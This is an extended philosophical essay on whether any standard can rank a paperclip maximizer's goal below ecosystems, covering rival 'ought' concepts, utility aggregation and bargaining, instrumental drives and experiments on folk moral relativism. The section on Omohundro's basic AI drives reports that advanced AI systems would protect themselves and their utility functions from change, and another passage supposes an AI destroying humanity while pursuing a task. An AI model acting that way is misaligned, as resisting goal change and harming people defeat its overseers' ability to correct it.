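Allan Gibbard has stressed that deliberation ends in a last "ought" before action, and perhaps every community that deliberates needs a word for it. Eklund points out that these words could still refer to different things in different communities, so the proposal must also establish that they refer to the same thing. The reference must be fairly definite too. If everyone's "ought" were so vague that draining the marsh and sparing it were both borderline cases, the communities would not have rival words, but the realist would have gained nothing. She would also have to show that "ought"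 picks out the acts she expects, because the proposal doesn't rule out that the maximizers might be the ones using the word correctly.

The main doubt is how a word's role in guiding action could fix what it refers to at all. Knowing that drivers go when a traffic light turns green isn't enough to know when it should turn green. Likewise, the rule "if you conclude that you ought to do something, do it" applies only after you have reached that conclusion and doesn't help you reach it. By contrast, the rules for "and" include one for when to assert a sentence containing it. Established theories of reference bring in other factors, such as what causes people to use a word or what they generally believe about the subject, and these can differ between communities whose words have the same role.

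The realist could build more into the role. R. M. Hare held that moral judgements prescribe actions, apply equally to all similar cases and override other considerations, and he tried to derive a form of consequentialism from these features. If his derivation worked, anyone who made moral judgements would be committed to that form of consequentialism. But the more features the role includes, the easier it is to imagine a community whose words lack one of them. Its members might guide their lives by judgements that don't have to treat similar cases alike. They would not be using "ought" in Hare's sense, and we could still wonder whether to go by their words or ours. Eklund calls this an embarrassment of riches. A role with few features probably doesn't fix a referent, but if a role has enough features to fix one, there are similar roles that would fix others.

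Eklund also discusses a shortcut proposed by Camil Golub, who argues that another community's concepts either compete with ours or don't. If they don't, we can ignore them. If they do, we can settle the matter by ordinary moral argument, for instance by pointing out that draining the marsh would flood the people downstream. Eklund replies that this would show our claims to be true and theirs false only if both were about the same thing, which is what needs explaining. He seems right, because the flood may not persuade people whose word for "ought" doesn't already take account of those downstream.

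McPherson (2018), in *Ardent Realism without Referential Normativity*, argues that the proposal would do nothing to secure ardent realism even if it were true, and that ardent realists can meet Eklund's challenge another way. The first claim is plausible. Even if the way language works prevents any other word from having the role of "ought", it doesn't follow that reality favours the acts that "ought" picks out. Similarly, a candidate who wins because nobody else can get on the ballot may not be the one the voters favour.

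### Moral standards as plural as geometries

Justin Clarke-Doane reaches a similar difficulty in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), where he compares moral questions with a question about parallel lines.

If a line crosses two others so that the angles between them on one side are 89° and 90°, the angles add up to less than 180°, and Euclid's parallel postulate implies that the two lines will meet on that side if extended far enough. In hyperbolic geometry they need not meet. Clarke-Doane says that the question whether such lines must meet has an answer if it is about physical space. But he thinks it has no objective answer as a question of pure mathematics, because the two geometries answer it differently and each is consistent if the other is. Anyone who insisted on one answer would only be telling us whether she meant Euclidean or hyperbolic lines.

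Suppose ethics is like this too. For every consistent moral theory there are properties that fit it, so besides goodness and obligation there are what Clarke-Doane calls "shgoodness" and "shobligation". Someone wonders whether to tell a lie that would do more good than harm. She learns that lying is obligatory and that not lying is shobligatory. A geometer could study both of two rival systems and stop worrying about which is correct, but this woman still has to decide whether to lie. Clarke-Doane concludes that someone could know all the facts, including all the moral facts, without having settled what to do.

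Eklund agrees that this kind of pluralism could matter but thinks Clarke-Doane has described it too loosely. "We ought to lie" and "we ought not to lie" can't both be true, however many other properties there are. If it is true that we ought to lie, that may be all a person needs to know to decide whether to lie. Eklund thinks the extra properties cause trouble only if other words with the normative role of "ought" could refer to them, which is the possibility his own case raises.

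He also asks what it means to say that deliberation is still incomplete. If it means that someone can know what she ought to do and feel no inclination to do it, many philosophers already accept that. If it means that she hasn't reached her last conclusion, it may be false, since "I ought not to drain the marsh" could be the last conclusion she draws.

Clarke-Doane can answer that what remains is a decision, not a belief. His *Précis of Morality and Mathematics* (2024) says that the facts don't settle what to do. He concludes that realism and objectivity can each hold without the other. In mathematics there are so many facts that most disputes are about what we mean. Practical questions can't be resolved that way and need a single answer, but only because they aren't questions of fact.

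Eklund wonders whether "what to do" might have a rival of its own, so that someone who had settled what to do could still ask about what to do\*. That worry seems less serious than the original one. "Ought" and "ought-clip" can coexist because they refer to different things, but a decision to drain the marsh and a decision to spare it can't both be carried out, whatever anyone calls them.

If Clarke-Doane is right, a conservationist who decides to spare the marsh settles her question without discovering that sparing it is the privileged option. The maximizer that decides to drain it doesn't overlook any fact either. She can still oppose its decision in the way that, on Gibbard's account, someone with a contrary plan does. Her decision may draw on everything she cares about, and most of us would make the same one. But to call it the correct decision, she would have to go back to "ought" or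 some other word that has a rival.

In *The Metaethics of AI*, Shamik Dasgupta draws a broader conclusion, that all ethical concepts are on a par and we must simply choose among them. Whether this follows from the symmetry between the columns depends on what "on a par" means. It could mean that nothing in the world singles out one concept. Ardent realists deny this, but they have trouble stating their view, which gives Dasgupta some support. If "on a par" instead means that the concepts are equally worth using, the claim can only be judged by some standard, like any claim that two goals are equally good. By our standard it is false, because a community that acted on "ought-clip" would kill everyone, and we ought not to adopt a concept that leads to that.

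People would choose between the concepts based on the concerns they already have, and a maximizer would choose by counting paperclips. The phrase "simply choose" may wrongly suggest that the chooser starts with no preferences.

### An "ought" relative to no standard

So far the realist has had one "ought" and the maximizers another, but we seem to have several of our own. In Plato's story, a shepherd called Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, and he uses it to kill the king and take the throne. Morally, he ought not to have done it, but if he only wanted a comfortable life, perhaps he ought to have as far as his own interests went. We naturally ask what he ought to have done, full stop. Philosophers call this the "ought simpliciter", an "ought" relative to no particular standard. The conservationist might mean this "ought" when she says that the maximizer ought to give up paperclips,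 and not only that it ought to by the standards of morality or of conservationists.

Some philosophers doubt that any one standard is privileged. Evan Tiffany, whose argument Derek Baker sets out in *Skepticism about Ought Simpliciter*, starts from the variety of reasons people give for what they do, including the law, good manners, beauty, their own futures and other people's needs. We have to weigh these reasons to reach a conclusion, and people weigh them differently. We can criticize how someone weighs them, but only from some standpoint, and people with other standpoints will criticize ours. Tiffany doesn't think this should stop anybody from taking sides. A hockey fan can wholeheartedly support Vancouver over Toronto without believing that some deep truth makes Vancouver the team to support, and he thinks a person can be partisan for morality in the same way.

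Baker thinks Tiffany has given grounds for pessimism about an ought simpliciter, and he offers a stronger argument. Gyges's problem was that he had too many oughts, so it isn't clear how giving him another would help. Whichever he ought simpliciter to do, killing the king is still immoral and refraining still costs him the throne. The new "ought" can settle the conflict only if it has some special authority over the others. Baker reviews philosophers' attempts to explain this authority and finds that they either assume it or talk about something else.

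Two standards can take account of the same things and weigh them differently, so the suggestion that the ought simpliciter takes everything into account doesn't pick out one standard. The maximizer could consider every effect of draining the marsh and give zero weight to all of them except the paperclips. If we add that the ought simpliciter weighs things as they ought to be weighed, we still need to know which "ought" that is.

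Another proposal is that anyone who ignores the ought simpliciter is irrational. But someone who ignores morality is immoral, and someone who ignores etiquette is rude, so we would have to explain in what sense being irrational is worse, since it isn't morally worse. A third proposal is that the ought simpliciter is whichever ought actually gets people to act. But a strong enough desire also gets people to act, as Gyges's desire for the throne did.

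Baker finds one account of the ought simpliciter that isn't circular, but he thinks it leads to absurd results. On this account, morality and self-interest each cover some of the reasons there are, and the ought simpliciter covers all of them. To rank above every other "ought" in this way, it must cover the reasons that belong to every social convention, including vile ones. The Mafia's code of silence would then give a gangster a genuine reason to torture an informer, even if he had come to hate the Mafia, though other reasons might outweigh it.

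Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the ought simpliciter with the example of Alfred, who is ill and can be cured only by a medicine that tastes terrible. He asks whether he really ought to take it. We tell him that in one sense he ought not to, because it would be unpleasant, and in another he ought to, because it would do him good. Thomson thinks he would ask again, "But ought I take it?" He seems to want an answer that isn't relative to either standard.

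Baker replies that Alfred may want to be moved rather than informed. He compares Alfred to someone who asks a friend to suggest a restaurant because he doesn't like any of the places he has thought of. This describes some requests for advice but not Alfred's. If a friend gave a stirring speech against the medicine and Alfred stayed in bed and died, the friend would have given Alfred what Baker says he may want, but would still have advised him badly. Baker can explain "badly" by standards the two friends share, such as concern for Alfred's life. That might be enough in Alfred's case, but we share no such standards with a maximizer.

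McPherson and Plunkett (2024), in *Fragmentation of Authoritative Normativity*, suggest that we can explain authoritative concepts by their function. We can explain money this way, by what people do with it, without finding a further property that all coins and banknotes share. The authoritative "ought" might then be the one whose function is to settle what to do when other standards conflict. Baker would ask whether it settles what people will do, which is psychology, or what they ought to do, which uses the word being explained. Explaining "ought" by its function might avoid this choice, because a thing can have a function without always performing it. Even so, the maximizers could have a word with the same function.

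An older argument against the sceptics uses cases where one reason is much stronger than the other. If a man could save a stranger's life by being ten minutes late for a haircut, he has a strong moral reason to stop and a very slight reason of convenience to go on. It seems plain that he ought to stop, and not only by the standard of morality. Yet on the pluralist view, which Spencer Case attacks in *Normative Pluralism Worthy of the Name Is False*, there is no overall verdict about this man, any more than there is about Gyges, and that is hard to believe. A pluralist can explain our confidence by saying that almost everyone cares more about a life than a haircut. But the maximizer cares about neither, so on this explanation it isn't overlooking anything obvious.

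### Supreme by which standard?

David Copp gave an influential argument for this kind of pluralism in *The Ring of Gyges* (1997). If one standard is to settle conflicts between the rest, it must be the most important standard. Copp thinks that nothing is important except as judged by some standard, so this standard must be the most important according to either itself or another standard. Ranking first by its own measure doesn't favor it over its rivals, since morality and self-interest each do the same. If another standard ranks it first, that other standard must have the authority to decide the matter, which would make it the most important instead and contradict the assumption. Copp concludes that no standard is supreme.

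The first half of this argument applies to the paperclip count. It is the most important standard when judged by itself, but that convinces nobody of its importance.

Owen McLeod replied that a standard might be supreme without anything making it so, just as Everest is the highest mountain without another mountain making it the highest. Baker accepts this answer. Many realists already believe that some facts about reasons have no further explanation, and he thinks they could say the same about which reasons matter most without assuming much more. He objects instead that we don't know what "matter most" means here. The comparison with Everest doesn't answer that objection, because we know what height is, and the dispute is over whether importance is anything like height.

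We can test Copp's argument by applying it to belief. Most of us think that people should believe what the evidence supports. But if we call evidence the supreme standard for belief, we must be judging it by some standard. If that standard is evidence, the justification is circular. If it is something else, such as usefulness, then usefulness is supreme instead. Copp's argument therefore implies that no standard for belief is supreme. A man who believes that the earth is flat because he finds the idea comforting would fall short only by the standard of evidence, which would have no authority over his own standard.

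Copp could accept some of this. When a mother goes on believing that her missing son is alive, the evidence may count against her belief and her peace of mind in favour of it, and it isn't absurd to say that there is no overall verdict. But the argument applies just as well to someone deciding whether to believe Copp's conclusion. If she dislikes it and keeps her old opinion for comfort, Copp can say that she has ignored a good argument, but not that she, or anyone else, ought simpliciter to follow it. His conclusion could still be true, since a claim can be true even if nobody is required to believe it.

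Baker considers the related objection that his own argument would discredit every normative concept, because none of them can be defined in other terms. He answers that "ought" and "reason" are ordinary words that we understand without definitions, while philosophers invented "normative authority" and "ought simpliciter" and so need to explain them. This answer works for the words, but less well for the thought that people should follow the evidence whether or not they care to. That thought is also familiar outside philosophy, for example to people who have argued with flat-earthers.

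Clarke-Doane accepts that the challenge to morality also applies to belief. His précis groups questions about what to believe with moral ones, and *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) raises the "New Open Question" for any kind of "ought", epistemic as well as moral. So not everyone who doubts the authority of morality has overlooked what that doubt implies about evidence.

Standards for belief also have a defence that final goals lack. An agent that ignores evidence will, like the believer in yellow signs, do worse at almost any goal it has. So agents with very different aims have a reason to follow the evidence, but only as a means, and only where being wrong would set back those aims. Someone who thinks we ought to follow the evidence even where a mistake would be harmless is claiming for that standard the kind of supremacy that Copp says no standard can have. She has good reason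 to look for a mistake in his argument, most likely in his assumption that importance always comes from some standard.

Rejecting that assumption answers Copp better than Eklund. A realist can now say that morality is supreme and that nothing makes it so, but the maximizers can say the same of the paperclip count, using their word "supreme-clip". Both statements can be true unless the realist can show that "supreme" and "supreme-clip" must refer to the same thing.

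## Scoring paperclips against ecosystems by a standard that favours neither

When two divorcing people both want the piano, a mediator usually looks for an arrangement that leaves them both as satisfied as possible, without asking who has the better taste. Someone tired of hearing that morality is supreme by moral standards and paperclips by paperclip standards might try the same approach with the maximizer and an agent whose only final goal is healthy ecosystems. Total satisfaction is defined without reference to paperclips or forests, so it looks like an external standard that favours neither.

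### Adding two agents' scores

We need numbers before we can add anything. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (second edition, 1947) showed how to get them from an agent's preferences between gambles. If those preferences meet a few conditions (one is that the agent never prefers A to B, B to C and C to A), a utility function can assign each outcome a score so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher probability-weighted average score.

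Suppose a planet could become all paperclips, all ecosystem, or a split between the two. The maximizer scores these outcomes 100, 0 and 60. The 60 means it is indifferent between the split and a gamble with a 60% chance of the all-paperclip planet and a 40% chance of the all-ecosystem one. Perhaps it scores the split above 50 because its share of the planet has most of the iron. The ecosystem agent scores the same outcomes 0, 1 and 0.5, so it is indifferent between the split and an even gamble on the other two outcomes.

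The numbers represent only such preferences. If u is a utility function for an agent, then so is u' = au + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number. For example, doubling the maximizer's scores and adding 10 gives 210, 10 and 130, and the split is still 60% of the way from the worst outcome to the best. Changing a can change which planet has the highest total, as the table shows, but changing b can't, because it adds the same amount to all three totals.

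| Scale | All paperclips | All ecosystem | Split | Highest total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores as given | 100 + 0 = 100 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 60 + 0.5 = 60.5 | All paperclips |
| Ecosystem agent's scores multiplied by 1,000 | 100 + 0 = 100 | 0 + 1,000 = 1,000 | 60 + 500 = 560 | All ecosystem |
| Both agents' scores run from 0 to 1 | 1 + 0 = 1 | 0 + 1 = 1 | 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1 | Split |

Each agent's preferences stay the same in every row. Anyone can put their favourite of the three planets first by choosing suitable units.

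### What a choice of scale assumes

The economist John Harsanyi thought that the units need not be arbitrary, because we compare people's satisfactions all the time. In *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, Harsanyi (2008) imagines that he has a ticket to a Mozart concert he can't attend, and wonders which of his friends would enjoy it most. He accepts that we can't add utilities unless they are in the same units. But he argues that people get different amounts of satisfaction from the same things because of their genes, upbringing and experience. If we knew all these characteristics, a single set of psychological laws would tell us how satisfied each person would be in any situation, and this would give us common units. We know little about those laws, so our comparisons will often be wrong, especially for people whose backgrounds are very different from ours, but that doesn't make them meaningless.

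This works only if the laws measure something both parties have, as two concertgoers both have enjoyment. Harsanyi thought we might never be able to tell whether admirers of very esoteric abstract art enjoyed it as much as they claimed. The maximizer is a harder case because it may not enjoy anything. Its score of 100 describes its preferences, which a machine without feelings could share. If the maximizer has no feelings, there may be no fact about how much of the ecosystem agent's satisfaction equals one unit of the maximizer's.

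If we rank the planets by how well off the worse-off agent is, as John Rawls's theory of justice might suggest, we have to compare the agents' levels of satisfaction, so b matters too. Adding 1,000 to each of the ecosystem agent's scores makes the maximizer the worse-off agent on every planet, so the all-paperclip planet comes first.

The scale from 0 to 1 seems to avoid the need for psychology, since it gives each agent the same range whatever it feels. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) discusses a similar method for someone who is unsure which moral theory is true. Each theory scores her options on its own scale, so she has the same difficulty adding them up. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed that she treat each theory's best available option as equally good, and each theory's worst as equally bad. He compared this to an election, which counts everybody's vote equally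 however strongly they feel.

Andrew Sepielli objected that Lockhart's rule was arbitrary, because we could just as well equalize the distance between each theory's best option and its average one. Amartya Sen had made a similar complaint about scoring people's preferences from 0 to 1. It would be just as symmetrical, he argued, to give each person's worst option 0 and make that person's scores for all the options sum to 1. Under Sen's alternative, the totals for our three planets are about 0.63 for all paperclips, 0.67 for all ecosystem and 0.71 for the split. The split still scores highest, but ecosystems now score above paperclips instead of tying with them.

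The result also depends on which options are on the list. Suppose we add a fourth option, turning the rest of the solar system into paperclips as well. The maximizer scores it 10,000 and the ecosystem agent scores it 0. When we rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1 again, the maximizer's score for the split falls from 0.6 to 0.006, and the split's total falls from 1.1 to 0.506. The all-ecosystem planet still totals 1, so it now beats the split, although neither agent has changed its mind about either option. We could avoid this by including every possible outcome from the start, but there may be no best outcome for the maximizer to score as 1, since there could always be more paperclips.

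MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord think Lockhart's rule also gives too much influence to theories that put nearly every option at the top or the bottom of their scale. In their example, Sophie is 99% sure of a kind of utilitarianism on which the worst possible act is to force ten billion people to live in agony, and 1% sure of a theory that absolutely forbids lying. If both theories have the same range, a single lie is as bad on the second as that agony is on the first. So under Lockhart's rule, Sophie must not lie to a murderer at her door, even to save her family.

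They prefer to equalize each theory's variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean, and argue that only this gives every theory "equal say". If we apply their method to the three planets, the split again scores highest, and ecosystems come second, just ahead of paperclips.

Even if variance is the right measure of equal say, we still need a reason to give the two goals equal say. Sepielli says that we can't be unfair to a theory in the way we can be unfair to a person. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord accept this, and defend equal say only as a way to reach a decision when there is no fact about how the theories compare. A goal seems more like a theory than a person in this respect. No judge would settle a dispute between an arsonist and a homeowner over a house by scoring their wishes from 0 to 1 and adding up the scores. Scoring paperclips and ecosystems this way assumes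 that both goals have an equal claim on the planet, which someone who thinks paperclips are a worse goal will deny.

### Bargaining instead of adding

The mathematician John Nash found a method that doesn't need a common scale. For each outcome, we take each agent's score and subtract its disagreement point, the score it would have got if the two had failed to agree. Then we multiply the two differences and choose the outcome with the highest product.

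Suppose that without an agreement both agents score 0, perhaps because they would fight and destroy the planet. With scores from 0 to 1, the products of their scores are 1 × 0 = 0 for all paperclips, 0 × 1 = 0 for all ecosystem and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the split. With the original scores, the products are 0, 0 and 30. Changing an agent's scale multiplies every product by the same amount, so the split has the highest product whatever units we use.

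But the result does depend on the disagreement points. The table shows the best bargain for three of them, using scores from 0 to 1 and allowing the agents to agree on a lottery.

| What happens without an agreement | Maximizer's score | Ecosystem agent's score | Bargain with the highest product |
|---|---|---|---|
| They destroy the planet | 0 | 0 | The split |
| They toss a coin for the whole planet | 0.5 | 0.5 | An 11 in 12 chance of the split and a 1 in 12 chance of all ecosystem |
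| They fight, and the maximizer probably wins | 0.7 | 0.1 | About a 53% chance of all paperclips, otherwise the split |

In the last row, the maximizer would turn down a simple split because it expects more from fighting. A maximizer certain to win would gain nothing from any agreement. Nash's method may be a good guide to the treaty two such agents would sign, but it gives the maximizer a larger share for being dangerous, which has nothing to do with whether paperclips are worth making.

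*A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, 2019) applies bargaining to a single person's doubts about morality. It treats her decision as a negotiation between parts of her, each committed to a different moral theory. These parts have no armies, but we still have to decide what would happen if they failed to agree.

### From planets to goals

All these methods rank planets. Lindenfors wanted to know whether preserving ecosystems was a better goal, and a ranking of planets doesn't tell him.

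We could change what the agents want. If both wanted paperclips, each would score an all-paperclip planet 1 on the scale from 0 to 1, for a total of 2. If both wanted ecosystems, an all-ecosystem planet would also total 2. Either is better than the 1.1 they get from the split, so by this standard it would be good for them to want the same thing, but it doesn't matter which.

Or we could rank goals by how fully an agent can satisfy them. Neither paperclips nor ecosystems would do well, because the easiest goal to satisfy would win. An agent that only wanted the planet to contain at least one pebble would score 1 almost whatever happened. By this standard, parents should hope their children want very little, and the father who refused to stop caring about his sick son and care about crosswords instead was making a mistake.

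Total satisfaction is also less neutral than it looked. An agent could have it as its final goal, and would then want to use the planet differently from the other two agents. Maximizing satisfaction is normally a worse goal than making paperclips when judged by the number of paperclips. The satisfaction standard is impartial between the paperclip maximizer and the ecosystem agent, but anyone who uses it has already decided that satisfaction is what counts.

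### What nearly every goal requires

Constitutivists look for a neutral standard in what acting itself involves, but another way is to start with what agents need whatever their goals. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, protect themselves from harm and their utility functions from change, and acquire resources and use them efficiently. He called these tendencies drives and said they will be present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips and one whose goal is to save marshes both need electricity, spare parts and knowledge of physics.

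In 2008, a reader of Yudkowsky's essays proposed that we adopt as final goals whatever a large majority of agents would pursue as means. He called these "universal instrumental values" and thought them more objective than the usual lists of human goods, such as happiness, knowledge and beauty.

Yudkowsky replied that nearly every agent finds it useful to travel, so by this rule we ought to drive around with no destination. Creativity, which the reader had suggested as one of his values, sounds more appealing, but travel qualifies just as well. Yudkowsky added that no action is useful to every possible agent, because there could be one that wanted only to avoid that action. Once we have settled how to count possible agents, there is an objective answer to how many of them pursue something as a means, but it would no more sway the maximizer than the answer to whether 91 is prime. The reader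 later accepted much of this criticism, including the point that being impressed by universality is already a preference.

Agents also agree less than they seem to, because each wants resources for itself. An agent that loves suffering and one that loves pleasure both need power, but each would prefer the other to have none. Similarly, Francis I of France and Charles V both wanted Milan, which put them in conflict.

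Even without the rivalry, being useful for most ends would not make something worth having for its own sake. Money is useful for buying nearly anything, but we think a miser who never spends it has missed its point. If electricity is valuable because it helps agents make paperclips, save marshes and win at Go, then it owes its value to those activities, and it is hard to see why it would be worth having if none of them were worth doing. Something useful can also be good in itself, as knowledge may be, but its usefulness doesn't show that it is.

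A better argument for pursuing common means applies to someone who doesn't yet know what is worth pursuing. She has good reason to stay alive, learn a lot and keep some money in the bank, because these will probably help whatever she decides. But they are only means to that later goal, so if she concludes that marshes are worth preserving for their own sake, she should be willing to spend her savings on them. The maximizer has no doubt that paperclips are worth pursuing, and it already pursues the common means as eagerly as anyone.

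#### Intelligence as the final goal

Some admirers of the philosopher Nick Land expect the distinction between means and ends to break down in very intelligent machines, with means such as intelligence becoming ends. A paperclip maximizer has to keep working out what counts as a paperclip as its understanding of physics changes, and they think this work will make it lose to rivals that value intelligence for its own sake. They say that even if it eliminated its rivals early, it would need constant ingenuity to stay in control.

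The maximizer could supply that ingenuity, since it will improve its intelligence whenever that leads to more paperclips. It might still lose to a rival that doesn't have to stop to make paperclips, but losing a competition doesn't mean having a worse goal. The scenario by Miller and colleagues, in which machines converged under competition, showed this.

One defender of the view says that a universe of paperclips would be dead, whereas growing intelligence is the only process we know of that can generate new value. Many people would agree that a universe with growing intelligence would be better. But if intelligence is good because it generates new value, it is again a means, and we need to know what makes the things it generates valuable.

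### What survives and what is worth wanting

Jamie Freestone, who writes about evolution and AI, argues that writers on the maximizer reverse means and ends. In his view, self-perpetuation is the only thing that deserves to be called a goal, and everything else organisms seem to aim at exists because it helps them survive and reproduce. For example, the bacterium *Aliivibrio fischeri* lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid, where it gets sugar and gives off light that hides the squid from predators below. The bacteria all release a small signalling molecule and light up only when they detect a high enough concentration of it, which indicates that they are crowded together and so probably inside a squid. Freestone thinks it would be backward to say that the bacteria survive in order to glow. Likewise, he argues, a paperclip maximizer must put its own survival first, or it will never make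 any paperclips.

He admits that the underlying claim, that whatever fails to perpetuate itself tends to disappear, is a tautology. He also admits that he regards all goals as partly illusory. The tautology doesn't make survival the only goal, just as a violinist's need to breathe doesn't make breathing the purpose of her playing.

The difference between the two goals shows when they conflict. Suppose the maximizer has used up all the other metal it can reach, and its own body contains enough for another million paperclips. It will have a simple machine melt it down if it can, whereas an agent that wanted only to survive would refuse. The maximizer would leave no successors, and natural selection would not favour its design, but it would have done exactly what it wanted. Freestone allows that an AI might destroy humanity while pursuing some task and then stop because it had no drive to keep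 itself going.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) gives a fuller account of how survival could lead to values. Unlike a river or a billiard ball, a living thing constantly rebuilds itself and dies if it stops. Some things help this process and others threaten it, and Heylighen thinks the distinction between good and bad began there. Even a simple cell has a membrane that lets in food and keeps out poisons. A sense of taste lets an animal spit out a bitter berry before the poison kills it, so the animal corrects its mistake instead of being eliminated by natural selection. Humans have added feelings, beliefs and social norms to these older mechanisms, and can choose goals far removed from their immediate needs.

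This may be a good explanation of how creatures came to care about anything, but it doesn't give us a standard for what they should care about. Bitterness began as a warning, but people who enjoy coffee aren't making a mistake. Heylighen also says that natural selection made animals selfish, and he traces wars and coups to the resulting drive for dominance. He is glad to think that language models lack this drive, and he wants them to apply human ethical values instead. So he can't be judging goals simply by whether natural selection produced them or whether they helped our ancestors survive.

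What helps one living thing survive may also kill another. A tapeworm benefits at its host's expense, and a plant's poison protects it by harming the animals that eat it. To say that an ecosystem is better than a heap of paperclips because it contains so many things that maintain themselves, we must also assume that what is good for those things matters. Many people will want to assume this, but it is a moral claim that the history of life doesn't establish.

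Heylighen thinks the maximizer itself is unrealistic, because too many variables interact for any physical computer to calculate a complete utility function for real decisions. This may well rule out a maximizer that always finds the best plan. But a maximizer could still be effective by estimating which plans are promising, just as chess programs beat the best human players without working out every possible game.

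### Whether the maximizer's own satisfaction counts

If everyone's satisfaction matters, perhaps the maximizer's does too, at least if satisfaction just means getting what one wants. If satisfaction is a feeling, we need to know whether the maximizer has feelings.

Heylighen denies that language models have feelings. In his view, to have a feeling is to experience something as good or bad for one's own life, and a language model has no process for keeping itself alive that a user's words could help or threaten. If the power failed, the model would stop without trying to restore it. This argument works less well for the maximizer, which would guard its power stations and repair its own damage. Heylighen could reply that it would do this only to make paperclips, and that it doesn't constantly rebuild itself as a cell does. But it isn't obvious why having feelings should require a system to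 preserve itself for its own sake or to rebuild itself constantly.

If the maximizer enjoys making paperclips, anyone who counts everyone's satisfaction has some reason to let it have some iron. A woman may help her brother photograph a rare bus because it will make him happy, without thinking that buses matter. Similarly, the maximizer's goal would matter only because of the enjoyment it brings the maximizer. If enjoyment were all that counted, and false reports of new paperclips made the maximizer just as happy, we wouldn't need to make any. The maximizer would object, since it wants paperclips rather than enjoyment. People who think that satisfaction means getting what one wants would have to agree that the false reports didn't satisfy it.

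The paperclip maker's enjoyment also wouldn't show that making paperclips was the best goal for it to have. If it could learn to enjoy looking after a marsh just as much, there would be more satisfaction overall, because the people and animals in its way would survive to enjoy things too. This comparison ranks the goals by their effects, much as the doctor ranked the widower's hobbies.

Judging by total satisfaction could also rank paperclips above ecosystems. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster" that gets far more satisfaction out of whatever it consumes than everyone else loses by giving it up. If the maximizer enjoyed each paperclip that much, maximizing total satisfaction would mean letting it take the planet apart. Many people regard this as an objection to the standard, though a committed utilitarian might accept the result.

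The maximizer may not need such strong feelings, because it can copy itself. If two maximizers and one ecosystem agent each score the outcomes from 0 to 1, the totals are 2 for all paperclips, 1 for all ecosystem and 1.7 for the split. A single copy moves the all-paperclip planet from a tie for last place to first. We could refuse to count copies as separate parties, but if they all have feelings, it is hard to see why only one should matter. The ecosystem agent could also copy itself, and the planet would then go to whichever agent copied itself faster.

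## The extraterrestrials who want pentagons: what people say in experiments

Several views about the paperclip maximizer depend on what people mean by words such as "wrong" and "better". Pigden thinks people mean to make claims that don't depend on anyone's values, Yudkowsky thinks "better" refers to a standard most humans share, and Finlay thinks it is always relative to some end. Psychologists can test these claims by asking people questions.

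Philosophers have mostly assumed that ordinary people are objectivists, who think that moral claims are true or false regardless of anyone's values. Sarkissian (2016) gives some of the reasons in *Aspects of Folk Morality*. People say that murder is wrong without adding "if you value human life". They argue about moral questions and expect reasons to change minds, which they seldom do about whether a drink tastes nice. Many also believe in a God who laid down one moral law for everybody.

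### A classmate and a Pentar

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism* (2011), suspected that earlier experiments had found so many objectivists because participants were judging disputes between similar people. The researchers compared morality with the seasons. If one person says January is a winter month and another says it isn't, we assume one of them is wrong, until we learn that the second lives in Australia.

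In their first study, 223 students in New York read about two acts. Horace kills his youngest child because he finds the child extremely unattractive, and Dylan tests an expensive new knife by stabbing a passerby. A classmate thinks each act is wrong, but someone else thinks it is permissible. For some students, that other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, a member of an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar. Pentars are extraterrestrials much like paperclip maximizers. They have no interest in friendship or love, and their main goal is to increase the number of equilateral pentagons in the universe.

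The students rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that at least one of the two parties must be wrong. The average was 5.4 when the classmate disagreed with Sam, 4.4 with the Mamilon and 3.2 with the Pentar (F(2, 218) = 20.7, p < .001). The identity of the other party accounted for about 16% of the variation in the answers (η² = 0.16).

The students disagreed a good deal about the Pentar, though the average doesn't show it. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the answers spread, was 2.28. It could not have been more than about 1.3 if nobody had answered above the midpoint of 4, so some students must have thought that the Pentar or the classmate was wrong.

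A second study, of 151 students in Singapore, found the same but weaker pattern (F(2, 146) = 3.1, p = .05, η² = 0.04). Sarkissian and colleagues then ran four more studies to address doubts about the result.

The students' average answers still fell when 61 of them in Charleston saw all three cases together and might have been embarrassed to answer differently, from 5.2 for Sam to 4.3 for the Mamilon and 3.7 for the Pentar. The location of the killing doesn't seem to explain the drop. In the fourth study, 118 students read about either American or Algerian wrongdoers, and the wrongdoer's nationality made no overall difference, while the identity of the person judging him still did.

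The fifth study tested whether students would say the same about any dispute with a stranger. At Duke University, 88 students considered a Mamilon who disagreed with a classmate. The average was 3.3 for disputes about robbing the Red Cross to pay for a holiday, or going shopping instead of taking a sick child to hospital. It was 5.5 for disputes about whether pasta grows on trees or Napoleon flew into battle in a helicopter.

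The last study, with 90 students, checked whether "wrong" had meant "unreasonable". Students were less inclined to say that one party's belief must be incorrect in the moral cases (2.9) than in the factual ones (4.7). But they were more inclined to say that one party must lack a good reason for the belief (4.4 against 3.0). They seem to have distinguished truth from justification. Both of these studies used the Mamilon, however, so we can't tell from them how students would have understood the same questions about a Pentar.

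### The 70% who called the other person mistaken

Goodwin and Darley (2008), in *The psychology of meta-ethics*, had found what looks like the opposite. They asked Princeton students whether they agreed with various statements, and then told them that another participant strongly disagreed. In 107 of 152 responses about moral statements, two from each of 76 people, the student said both that the statement could have a correct answer and that the other person was surely mistaken. Writers often summarize this as 70% of people calling the other person mistaken about moral matters, but the 70% is a share of responses rather than people. In an earlier experiment, which asked whether each statement was true, false or an opinion, the corresponding figure was 50 out of 100.

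The answers also depended heavily on the issue. In the experiment that produced the 70%, 83% of participants thought there could be a correct answer about whether it is wrong to rob a bank to pay for an expensive holiday. Only 22% thought so about abortion and 17% about assisted death. Goodwin and Darley based the questions about disagreement on statements each participant had a strong opinion about, and participants tended to be more objectivist about those.

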